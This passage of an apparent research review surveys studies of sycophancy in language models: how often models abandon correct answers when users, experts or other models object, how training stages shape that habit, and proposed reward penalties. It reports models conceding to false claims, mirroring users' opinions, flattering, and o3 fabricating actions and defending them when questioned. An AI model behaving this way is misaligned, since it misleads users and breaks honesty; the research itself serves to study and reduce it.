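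| User's message with full reasoning, formal wording | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User's message with the bare answer, formal wording | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be X." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The same reasoning persuaded models more often as a user's message than in the comparison. The gap was widest for the Llama models (86.0% against 56.5% for Llama 3.3 70B), while for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini it was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, adopting the user's answer 37.6% of the time and the rival answer in the comparison 46.1% of the time.

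However, the two conditions differ in more than the presence of a user. The comparison prompt asked the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before choosing, whereas the formal user message asked only for a letter. Some of the extra yielding may therefore come from the model having less opportunity to reason before answering.

The wording also complicates the contrast between the two bare answers, 84.5% and 24.1%. The formal message included a request to "assess the following reasoning" but no reasoning, so the model had good reason to ignore it. The other message, "The answer should be X", can sound like an instruction, so a model that complies may be following what it takes to be an order rather than trying to please.

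In that condition, the model acts as the judge. It picks between two written answers without being told which one is its own, and nobody decides whether it argued well. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model holds its ground when a third party gives the verdict.

Models responded partly to the quality of the argument, although a flat assertion swayed them more than any argument did. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the quality of the original reasoning and the objection on a 25-point scale in 319 of the disputes. On average, the objection scored 0.89 points higher than the original reasoning when the challenged model gave way, and 2.58 points lower when it didn't.

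Another way to isolate the user is to change the pronoun. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models went along with an opinion more often when the prompt put it in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe"). The increase averaged 13.6% and appeared at every level of expertise that the prompts gave the speaker. This suggests that models favor users, but a model could also reasonably give less weight to a reported belief because the speaker may not share it.

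### Users against professors, textbooks and tools

Itai Shapira, who led the theoretical work on reward gaps, has since co-written a different account of why models yield. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models defer to a user's false claims because they take a useful behavior too far: they need to revise their answers when the prompt supplies new information, but they give a user's unsupported word too much weight.

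To test this, they gave hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make it tempting, they picked the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked as most plausible. Then they varied the source of the claim: the user ("I believe the answer is…"), a friend or another person the user had asked, a professor, a textbook, several experts in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

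The models gave way to credible outside sources far more often than to the user, and to the user more often than to the friend or unnamed person. The lookup tool's official result was especially influential, but most models gave way nearly as often when a user merely reported that a tool had returned the same answer. So most of the effect seems to come from a lookup's value as evidence, and only a little from whether the result comes directly from the tool or through the user.

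The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more reliable, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%.

How much a challenge should change a model's confidence depends on how reliable the challenger is. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 90% sure of its own. If an independent source that is right 90% of the time gives the other answer, the model's confidence should fall to 50%. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the model should still be about 86% sure. With two options, then, the model should switch only when the source's reliability exceeds its own confidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad use this kind of calculation as a standard for judging whether a change is warranted, but they don't assume that models reason this way.

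Every claim except the tool result reached the model through the user, which is a weakness of the design. A user who quotes a textbook may seem to agree with it, so the model could be following the book to please her. The researchers therefore had the user and another source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source over the user, often by a large margin, which a rule of agreeing with the user can't explain.

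The gap between responses to the user and to the friend is the best sign of an effect specific to users, since neither offers any support for the claim. The pronoun experiment also found this gap.

Most of these prompts contained the claim from the start, so the model had no earlier answer to give up. In an appendix, the researchers also tested concession directly by having each model answer first and then sending the claim in a follow-up that began "Are you sure?" The main patterns held, with credible sources still more persuasive than the user, though the size of the effects varied with the model and the source. For the same question and the same wrong answer, yielding in one format was only moderately correlated with yielding in the other (r = 0.49), so a test that puts the user's belief in the first message is only a rough guide to how a model behaves after it has given an answer.

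### An answer the user will never see

A user is both the source of a claim and the audience for the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad separated these roles by telling models either that the user would read the reply and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it and the user would never learn what it said. If models defer to please the user, they should defer less when the user won't see the reply.

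The user's false belief made all four models more likely to choose the wrong answer, by a similar amount in both conditions.

The researchers checked whether the models took the instructions about the audience into account. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what would determine the score. They also added a side task in which models chose between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number regardless. In half the versions, the better choice depended on the audience. The researchers report that the models understood the arrangement and used this information when it affected which option was better.

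The null result is informative but narrow in scope. In both conditions, the prompt told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, so the user's approval did not officially affect the score. The conditions differed only in whether the user could see the answer. The model still deferred, which is some evidence against the view that models calculate what will earn them approval. But the experiment had no condition in which the user's approval did count, so it can't show whether removing that incentive reduced deference equally in both conditions.

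The format also gave the models little room to please anyone, because they could return only an option letter. A user's presence might still affect a model's tone, its hedging or how it explains a disagreement.

Models can adapt to an audience when the prompt gives them a reason. In Carro and colleagues' study, debating models switched sides to suit a described judge they had to convince. The models in this test answered factual questions without having to convince anyone, and they didn't adapt to their audience.

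### The cost of yielding less

A model that resists users might have good judgement, or it might be stubborn. To find out which, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often each model adopted an answer when the user endorsed it and when a source described as trustworthy did. Half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and on these the user or source endorsed the right answer.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much better on a typical sycophancy test, but it barely distinguished between a user's hunch and a textbook, and it resisted corrections that would have helped it.

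These percentages mix true claims with false ones, so 21% is not the rate at which Opus 5 abandons right answers. The researchers point out that differences between models could also reflect how sure each is of its first answer, because a very confident model resists everyone. They tried to rule this out by changing one model at a time. They told models not to be overly agreeable with the user and, for two small open models, also altered the internal signals associated with deference. These measures made models less likely to adopt either the user's answer or the trustworthy source's answer. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. The instructions mentioned only the user, so models seem to have applied them to everyone.

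In a comparison of training methods, a model trained with a new rater might concede less to users only because it is less willing to change its mind in general.

### Removing the weights behind deference

The two habits might occur together by coincidence, or they might come from the same parts of the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad examined Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models small enough to edit. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given way to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For every eligible weight (the numbers that training adjusts), they estimated how much less likely these replies would become if they set it to zero. They then set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to matter most for giving way, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary answers.

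Llama changed its answer under a user's influence 57.4% of the time before the edit and 37.5% afterwards. When the user pushed back after the model had answered, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6% for Llama and from 38.1% to 14.8% for Qwen. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location changed almost nothing. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and coding mostly changed little, though a few fell by three or four points.

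The researchers chose the weights without using any examples that involved outside sources, but the edit also made the models less responsive to those sources. They measured the shift toward a suggested answer in log-odds, where 0 means no shift. When Llama was initially wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the edit reduced the shift by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86. When Llama was initially right and the user suggested a wrong answer, the edit reduced the shift by only 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. The edit therefore weakened Llama's useful shift more than the harmful one it was meant to reduce. It worked better on Qwen, where the useful shift fell by 25% and the harmful one by 42%.

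The team also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. The new set of 1,000 weights shared 38.8% of its members with the original set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen, while a set selected for plain factual recall shared about 1%. Repeating the original selection with different examples of users' influence gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%, which is about the most one could expect. The overlap between the user and reliable-source sets is a little under half of that maximum, so many of the weights behind users' influence could be specific to users.

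The edit didn't reliably reduce flattery or emotional validation. Average positivity toward users' essays, poems and mathematics stayed about the same in Llama and rose in Qwen. Giving up a disputed fact and praising a bad poem may therefore be separate habits, and a rater could reward one without strengthening the other. OpenAI's account of the GPT‑4o update was mostly about flattery and validation, so it is unclear how much that episode applies to disputed facts.

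### Friends, experts and other models

None of these challengers was an AI model with its own opinion. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared human and AI sources by telling four models how others had answered the same question. The sources were the user's friends, domain experts or other language models, in unanimous groups of one to nine. The study used 300 yes/no questions from each of three sets, testing reading, reasoning and moral judgement. The reported answers were right half the time, so they carried no information overall, but the models could not know this.

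With nine sources giving the wrong answer, this is how often the models gave it too:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends influenced the tested models about as much as other models did, within two percentage points. The tested models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong even without an outside opinion, so nine mistaken friends or models had only a modest effect on those questions.

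In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models under test changed their own answers in only 4–13% of cases. When the human was an expert, those changes went toward the human 91% of the time on reading questions, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral questions. When the human was a friend of the user, only 28–40% of the changes went toward the human, and the rest went toward the other language model.

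However, it isn't obviously a fault for a model to follow nine experts who agree. Their answers were random in this experiment, but a unanimous panel of experts is usually right. The study also never had the user state a view, and the models saw the other answers before giving their own, so it measures how much those answers influence a model, not whether the model gives up its own answer when challenged.

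### Disagreement from another assistant

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, had five models answer 1,989 yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, each accompanied by an excerpt meant to settle it. The model then reconsidered its answer after nobody objected, after "another assistant" disagreed, or after another assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The other assistant gave the opposite answer without reasons.

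GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the assistant disagreeing with it was anonymous and 16.9% when that assistant was a specialist. No user's opinion was involved, which suggests that models do not yield only to users. Disagreement from a specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

The specialist label itself made four of the five models change their answers more often. The extra changes lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 5.19 points but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the fifth model, changed its answers less often and became 2.37 points more accurate.

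The prompts in that test contained different amounts of filler text, which might have affected the results. Tang and Lin therefore ran a stricter version, in which an anonymous assistant and a specialist gave the same two-sentence argument in otherwise identical prompts. The specialist label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points for GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) showed a smaller effect of about 2.0 points on average. The effect was in the same direction for all four, but too small to be conclusive for any one of them. These prompts did not present the model's earlier answer as its own previous turn, so they test how it weighs a source more than how it handles being contradicted.

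Casting doubt on the specialist by adding "but they may be wrong" also lowered the rate of changed answers, from 7.8% to 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 13.6% to 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. This agrees with the results for stated accuracy. In both studies, models treated a label as evidence of how reliable a claim was.

### When changing an answer pays

Tang and Lin also worked out when a model gains by reconsidering. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right, h the rate at which it changes right answers, and b the rate at which it changes wrong ones. For yes/no questions,

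change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

The model gains only if b / h is larger than a / (1 − a). For a model that starts out 90% right, a / (1 − a) is 9, so it must be nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to break even. The required ratio is lower for less accurate models.

In the version with identical arguments, GPT-4o mini corrected 70.0% of its mistakes when a specialist disagreed and abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Because 91.8% of its initial answers were right, the corrections added about 5.7 percentage points to its accuracy and the abandoned answers removed about 25.4, a net loss of 19.7 points. Among the models Tang and Lin tested with bare disagreement from a specialist, only Claude Opus 4.8 cleared its threshold, and it hardly ever changed an answer.

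Kim and Khashabi's models started out right about half the time by design, so any tendency to change wrong answers more readily than right ones improved accuracy. By the same arithmetic, if "The answer should be X" had the same effect on a more accurate model, yielding to it would improve accuracy only when fewer than 55% of the model's first answers were right. For the side-by-side comparison, the limit is about 64%.

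These thresholds assume that right and wrong answers attract objections equally often. Real users probably object more to wrong answers, which makes yielding to users a better choice than the formula suggests. The size of this effect depends on how well users can spot mistakes, which will differ between a dispute about someone's own medical history and one about the length of February 1900.

### Users who argue instead of asking

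Most of these challenges were a single message. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) studied longer disputes, in Brazilian Portuguese, between 13 assistants and a simulated user. The disputes covered 38 topics, such as abortion, free will and vaccine safety. In one version, the user pressed the assistant for its opinion over five turns. In the other, the user argued one side with growing force and never asked for an opinion. Another model then judged the assistant's final position.

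Assistants mirrored whichever side the user took at a median rate of 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued. Most assistants that seemed to have a view when questioned directly no longer expressed it when the user argued. In one exchange about abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user who supported decriminalisation that it would "stop playing devil's advocate".

The rise may partly reflect how assistants handle questions about their opinions. A model asked for its opinion can reply that it has no personal views, which isn't mirroring, but that reply is less natural when nobody has asked. Many of the topics also have no agreed right answer, so mirroring the user isn't necessarily capitulation. Still, unlike debaters, the assistants had no instructions to keep a side, and they usually ended up agreeing with the user.

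### Who is in the prompt and who rated the training

All of these experiments change the prompt, not the model. Telling a trained model such as GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Opus 5 that a private grader will read its answer doesn't alter what earned reward during training. The null result in the private-grader test is therefore evidence against an audience effect in use, in which the model adjusts its answer to who is watching, but it isn't direct evidence against the claim about training.

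If training on users' ratings had made concession a habit, models would probably concede regardless of who read the reply, because a model trained that way usually has no information about who is rating it. A large difference between the two audiences would have been strong evidence that models knowingly seek approval, but the lack of one is not evidence against an unthinking habit.

Positive results have the same limit. Models yielded more to a user than to a friend the user quoted, as one would expect if users had rewarded them for yielding. But people also tend to accommodate whoever they are talking to, and a model could have learned this from its pretraining text or from the example replies it was trained to imitate.

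Approval training may contribute both to models' habit of giving in to users and to their habit of updating on good sources, because raters who like to see a model accept a correction from a textbook will reward that too. Outsiders can't learn much about this by comparing finished models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the same company and differ by 57 points in how often they adopt a user's answer, but nobody can tell whether the raters contributed to that difference without knowing who rated each model.

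These prompts would be more revealing if researchers ran them on the same model before and after approval training. If users' ratings teach models to defer to users in particular, "I believe the answer is X" should gain more influence over the model's answers than "a friend thought the answer was X". If the training only makes models more responsive to whatever they read, both phrases should gain influence.

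## How much of the behaviour comes from approval training rather than from other stages?

A model could learn to give way before approval training, either from pre-training text in which people accept corrections or from the helpful assistants it imitates in supervised fine-tuning. If those stages produce most of the yielding, who rates the replies later can't matter much.

Outsiders usually can't check which training stage produced a behaviour, because developers rarely publish the versions of a model from between stages. Yang and colleagues therefore used three small open families whose developers do publish them: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. They ran the same three tests on each version. The first used SycEval's rebuttals on 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. In the second,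 a user describes her background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. In the third, called ELEPHANT, a judging model checks whether the assistant's advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The table shows each score, in per cent, before and after preference training. Higher means more sycophantic.

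| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers after a rebuttal | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering or evasive advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model already had at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four increases were in OLMo.

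The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. It compares Tülu's opinion score after supervised fine-tuning (84.8) with its final score (92.0), but a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50 on that test. Measured from 50, Tülu had 83% of its final lean after supervised fine-tuning. The base model already scored 72.1, so the later stages added 19.9 points, of which preference training contributed 7.2, or more than a third. Most of that 7.2-point gain came from philosophy questions, where Tülu's score rose from 77.2% to 90.4%.

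Averages also obscure some changes in the advice test. On Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster, OLMo validated the poster's feelings more often after preference training (87.6%, up from 74.0%) but accepted the poster's framing less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%).

### What happened to disputed answers

Only the rebuttal test measures concession. Each cell below shows how often the model abandoned a right answer, then how often it replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

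| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9 / 73.0 | 53.4 / 77.1 | 48.0 / 74.1 |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4 / 65.7 | 60.5 / 76.4 | 63.8 / 71.2 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0 / 64.6 | 50.9 / 70.0 | 45.1 / 78.5 |

Base models yielded most often and barely distinguished good rebuttals from bad ones. OLMo's base model was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. After preference training, Tülu abandoned fewer right answers and accepted more corrections, so its judgement improved. SmolLM3 abandoned slightly fewer right answers but also accepted slightly fewer corrections, though the drop in corrections is within the margin of error. OLMo abandoned more right answers and accepted fewer corrections.

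The base models' figures are the least reliable in the table. A base model has no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave it a transcript ending with the label "Revised Answer:", which strongly prompts a new answer, whereas the chat versions received the rebuttal as an ordinary message. Base models also tended to keep writing and invent further questions, which the team removed by searching the output for phrases that typically marked the extra text.

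A second study of the same Llama base model suggests that wording matters. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, giving base models three sample exchanges first. They then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and asked for a best guess. The Llama base model abandoned 47.8% of its right answers, and Tülu abandoned 59.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 37.9% after preference training.

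Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate in one study and raised it in the other. In both studies, preference training made Tülu hold on to right answers more often.

Other results show that imitation can produce yielding without a rater. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, SmolLM3 was trained on a mix of text that included a lot of worked reasoning. After that stage, it abandoned 24.5% of its right answers when challenged. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 53.4% overall, and from 8.2% to 37.0% on mathematics problems. Possibly the earlier version redid the calculations because it wrote out its reasoning in its replies, while the later one simply accepted the user's claim.

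Sun and colleagues also trained two Gemma models themselves, first on about 10,000 example conversations and then on about 7,000 preference pairs. The 2-billion-parameter model abandoned 2.0% of its right answers before this training, 63.0% after the examples, and 56.0% after the preference pairs. The first figure may be low only because the base model repeated itself whatever came next. The 9-billion-parameter model's rate hardly changed, going from 58.0% to 59.2% and then to 55.3%.

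However, preference training made Tülu less persistent in another of the team's tests, where the model is given a stance on a controversial question and the user repeats the same disagreement every turn. On average, Tülu first abandoned its stance at turn 2.71 before preference training and at turn 0.99 afterwards, and the number of times it switched sides rose from 1.26 to 3.12. The same training run therefore made the model more persistent about facts but much less persistent about contested opinions, so generalising from a test of one to the other would give the wrong direction.

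### Does this contradict the reward-gap results?

Shapira and colleagues' theorem takes the starting share of concessions as given, so it would conflict with the checkpoint results only if the reward had favoured concession on most of the disputed questions and the models had still conceded less.

Their own measurements suggest the opposite, since public reward models favoured agreement on only 30–40% of prompts. On that evidence, we should expect preference training to reduce yielding by roughly a modest amount on average, while increasing it on some prompts.

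In the simple version of the formula, training multiplies the odds of conceding by e^(β × gap), so the change in those odds gives an estimate of β × gap. For SmolLM3 the odds of abandoning a right answer fell from 1.15 to 0.92, which implies a β × gap of −0.22. The figure is −0.23 for Tülu and +0.14 for OLMo, so training made SmolLM3 and Tülu slightly less likely to concede and OLMo slightly more likely. These estimates are rough because they treat a thousand different questions as one prompt and assume that training reached the formula's ideal solution. Direct preference optimisation and its variant APO, which SmolLM3's developers used, only approximate that solution.

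One of Yang and colleagues' findings fits less neatly. They defined a "sycophancy direction" as the average difference in a model's internal activity between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's opinion, and measured how far each piece of training text pointed that way. In all three model families, the replies that raters preferred pointed further that way than the replies they rejected, yet two of the three models then gave up fewer right answers.

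The likely reason is that the direction measures agreeableness rather than yielding on facts. It was derived from opinion questions, and adding a lot of it to a model's activations tended to make the model answer "Agree" even where disagreeing would have pleased the user. One of the highest-scoring training examples is a word problem about the cost of a family's trip to the pool, which contains no flattery. The preference data may have rewarded both a warm tone and correct answers.

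This also weakens the argument based on data volume. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from that stage. But if the score partly reflects cheerful wording and named characters, a high total doesn't necessarily mean the models had much practice at giving way. The number of examples is also a poor measure of their effect, because preference training uses the contrast between two replies, and one pair can teach something that many single examples don't.

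### Whose approval was it?

For the claim about challengers and raters, the main gap in the checkpoint study is that it names the preference datasets but not who rated the replies. If the prompt writers rated them, the falls in yielding would count against the idea that challengers reward capitulation. If separate annotators or a judging model rated them, the falls are roughly what the claim predicts for judges.

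The two falls in yielding aren't independent either. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu's preference data and added a second set of pairs, whose name suggests that the replies came from a large and a small Qwen model. If the larger model's reply was automatically treated as the better one, that second set doesn't record anyone's approval. OLMo, the one family with its own preference data, yielded more afterwards. So the evidence on rebuttals comes from roughly two sources of preference data, which had opposite effects.

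Approval may also have had an influence earlier than it seems. Frontier models wrote a good part of the example conversations in these supervised datasets, and those models had been through preference training themselves. A model trained to imitate them could pick up a habit they had learned from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the recipes of the frontier models are private. Their finding therefore suggests that most of the sycophancy was present before these developers began their own preference training, but it doesn't rule out that raters contributed to it.

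Training on a supervised dataset written entirely by people, or by a model that had never had approval training, would distinguish between the two possibilities. The three models are also small, and their preference stages were short compared with what a large company might run. Where a company trains heavily on users' ratings, as OpenAI seems to have done with the GPT‑4o update, the preference stage could well matter more.

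### Giving way to whoever is there

If a model learns to yield before raters judge its answers, Sun and colleagues suggest that it is yielding to the mere presence of someone to answer. The training that teaches a model to reply to a person also teaches it to follow that person's wishes.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They looked for features that respond when a text is addressed to someone, comparing the model's own chat format with unfamiliar formats, instructions to reply with instructions to continue a passage, and opinions beginning "I think" with opinions credited to a friend or colleague. In most cases, deleting these features made both base models and chat models worse at working out who was being spoken to in a group chat, so both kinds can recognise an addressee.

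The sycophancy tests were then repeated with the features strengthened or weakened. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, 58 of 60 comparisons moved significantly in the expected direction, and in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 54 of 60 did. In the base versions, the counts were 0 of 32 for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. Adding random features had no such effect.

The shifts were modest for disputed answers. Without intervention, Gemma abandoned 75.5% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" The rate was 85.1% with the strongest push to increase the sense of an addressee and 73.5% with the opposite push. Llama's corresponding rates were 72.1%, 75.4% and 67.0%. Most of the yielding remained when the sense of an addressee was reduced, so that sense can't fully explain it.

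The contrast between base and chat models may be partly an artefact, because the team chose different features and strengths for each. To address this, they applied the same feature, taken from the base model, to both versions. When a user stated a wrong answer and asked "Am I right?", the feature raised Gemma's rate of saying yes by 2.5 percentage points in the base version and 36.4 in the chat version. For Llama the increases were zero and 0.4 points, so that part of the evidence comes from Gemma. On moral questions, the feature had a stronger effect on the chat versions of both models.

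These chat models had been through every later training stage, so the steering results can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of approval training. The Gemma models that the team trained itself can be used to separate them. In one experiment with these models, the training conversations labelled the other speaker "John" instead of "user", and the instructions named John as the person to address. If training teaches a model to yield to a particular person, the trained model should give way to John more than to strangers.

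The smaller model abandoned 56.0% of its correct answers when John objected and about 59% when the objector had one of five names it had never seen in that role. For the larger model, the rates were 55.3% and about 54%.

The experiment changed the name of the person talking to the model but not that person's role. Neither John nor his replacements had rated anything, so the result doesn't test whether models favour their raters. It does suggest another explanation for the pattern that the claim describes. A model might yield to anyone in the user's place, including a judge who questions a consultant, but resist an opposing debater because the debater's words appear in a transcript and nobody has trained the model to answer to him. That would produce chat assistants that yield and debaters that persist, even if the same people rated both.

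Approval training can't be the only influence, since the GPT‑5.6 and Claude 5 models in the study of in-context updating followed a textbook over the user. A simple check would be to present the same objection once from the user and once from a named opponent in a transcript, before and after each stage of training.

### Models that dig in

Some models instead defend a falsehood when the user questions it. A well-known example is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Futurism, the nonprofit research company Transluce found in tests that o3 "further justifies hallucinated outputs when questioned by the user". The model sometimes claimed to have used a laptop, which it did not have.

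One suggested explanation is the training. OpenAI wrote in o3's system card, the safety document published at launch, that it trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. If programs graded most of the answers, users' feelings did not affect the reward, and the model might have had less reason to learn to please them.

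That argument has a gap, because removing the reward for giving way doesn't add a reward for standing firm. If nobody objects while the model is working on a problem, there are no conceding or persisting replies to reward, so the habit from earlier stages should stay roughly the same.

The checkpoint study gives a small test of this. After preference training, OLMo and Tülu went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OLMo then abandoned more of its right answers under rebuttal (67.9%, up from 63.8%), with a larger rise on the mathematics problems (60.6%, up from 53.5%). It also sided with users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%, the largest rise of any late stage in the study. Tülu barely changed, at 45.7% against 45.1%. If programs checked all the answers, as the method's name implies, training without a rater made neither model more persistent and made OLMo more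 compliant. Both models are far smaller than o3 and had far less of this training, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Outcome grading could explain the fabrications better than it explains the stubbornness, because a program that checks only the final answer never penalises a false account of how the model reached it. The fabrications may also come from pre-training. When asked how it got a number, a model may imitate what a person would say, and a person would often truthfully say that they had run the calculation on their own computer.

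"Did you really run this?" challenges what the model did, while SycEval's rebuttals propose another answer. A model can give way easily to those rebuttals but not to this question, because there is no rival answer to adopt and the user may be hoping to hear yes.

o3 also had more fabrications to defend. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, it made things up 33% of the time, about twice the rate of the previous reasoning model, and the smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time. A model that makes up twice as much and defends the same share of it will seem twice as stubborn to users. OpenAI said it didn't yet know why the rates had gone up. To show that training made a model more likely to defend its fabrications, someone would have to measure how often it admits them when a user questions it, both before and after the outcome-graded stage. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

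## Can training reward the right response whoever objects?

A model with good judgement concedes when an objection is sound and persists when it isn't, whether the objection comes from a user, an expert or an opposing debater. Lowering the concession rate doesn't by itself improve this judgement. Suppose a model faces 100 objections, half of them sound, and concedes to 40 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones. Training that cuts its concessions from 60 to 40 might remove the 20 concessions to unsound objections or 20 of the concessions to sound ones, and the new rate would be the same.

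*Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged the answers of models that reason about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash capitulated least often but also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 capitulated about as rarely and accepted substantially more of them.

### A rater who didn't write the objection

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the reply. If the author-coupling conjecture is right, these raters should reward correction more often than users do, though the evidence for the conjecture is only indirect.

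An outside rater can share the user's mistake, follow instructions that put the user's feelings first, or reward the better-sounding reply because she can't check the facts. More time and access to sources would help with the last problem. Users also know things that outsiders don't, such as whether the code ran. A developer might therefore use outsiders only to rate replies to objections and keep users' ratings for everything else.

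That compromise would fail if the habit of yielding spreads from the other ratings, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it can. A search of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the public preference data for OLMo 3, for phrases such as "no, that's wrong" found no obvious examples of sycophantic agreement. OLMo still abandoned more right answers after its preference training. The search could have missed subtler examples, but if the model learns to yield from ratings of other conversations, changing who rates the disputes may not be enough.

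### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the ratings alone and correcting the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Its size is

λ = max(0, ln(C / K) / β)

C is again the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing replies, and K is the average among the others. In the first leap-year example, agreeing replies scored 1, the others scored 0 and β was 1, so λ is 1. The penalty cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the model still concedes 40% of the time, compared with 64% without the penalty.

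The right penalty can differ from the average reward gap. In the example where one persisting reply in ten explained the 400-year rule brilliantly, the gap was 0.7, but at β = 0.5 the formula gives a penalty of 0.40. At β = 2 it gives zero, because training already favours persistence.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the outcome of training as little as possible while ensuring that the model doesn't agree with false beliefs more often than the base model did. It doesn't reduce agreement below the base model's rate. If most yielding comes from earlier stages of training, as the released training checkpoints suggest, the penalty would leave most of it in place.

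The penalty also depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which could be a judging model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a reply can endorse a belief by omission. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

Someone must also know that the user's belief is false. If the system treated a sound objection as a mistake, the same penalty of 1 would hold concessions at 40% even when raters rightly wanted more. Working out λ for every prompt would take too much computing power, so the paper suggests one value for all false-belief prompts. Agreement then wouldn't rise on average, but it could still rise on some prompts.

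Shapira and colleagues worked out the penalty only in theory. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several replies. It is still unknown whether a model trained with the minimal penalty would keep the other benefits of approval training.

### Rewarding the right answer after a challenge

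If an answer key or a program can check the answer, training can reward the model for being correct after the objection instead of for gaining anyone's approval. Conceding then increases the expected reward whenever the objection makes the challenger's answer more likely to be correct than the model's.

Training can reward the right response whoever objects only if it includes sound objections. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes training examples in which someone argues for a wrong answer and the model always replies "I maintain my answer". A model could do well on these by ignoring all objections.

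In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct final answers and each reasoning step that reduced uncertainty about the answer. They report that the method improved truthfulness under pressure by 31.9% to 46.4%. But in both kinds of prompt they define, the user is wrong, either challenging a correct answer or including an error in the question, so the model earns the same reward for being correct as for refusing to yield.

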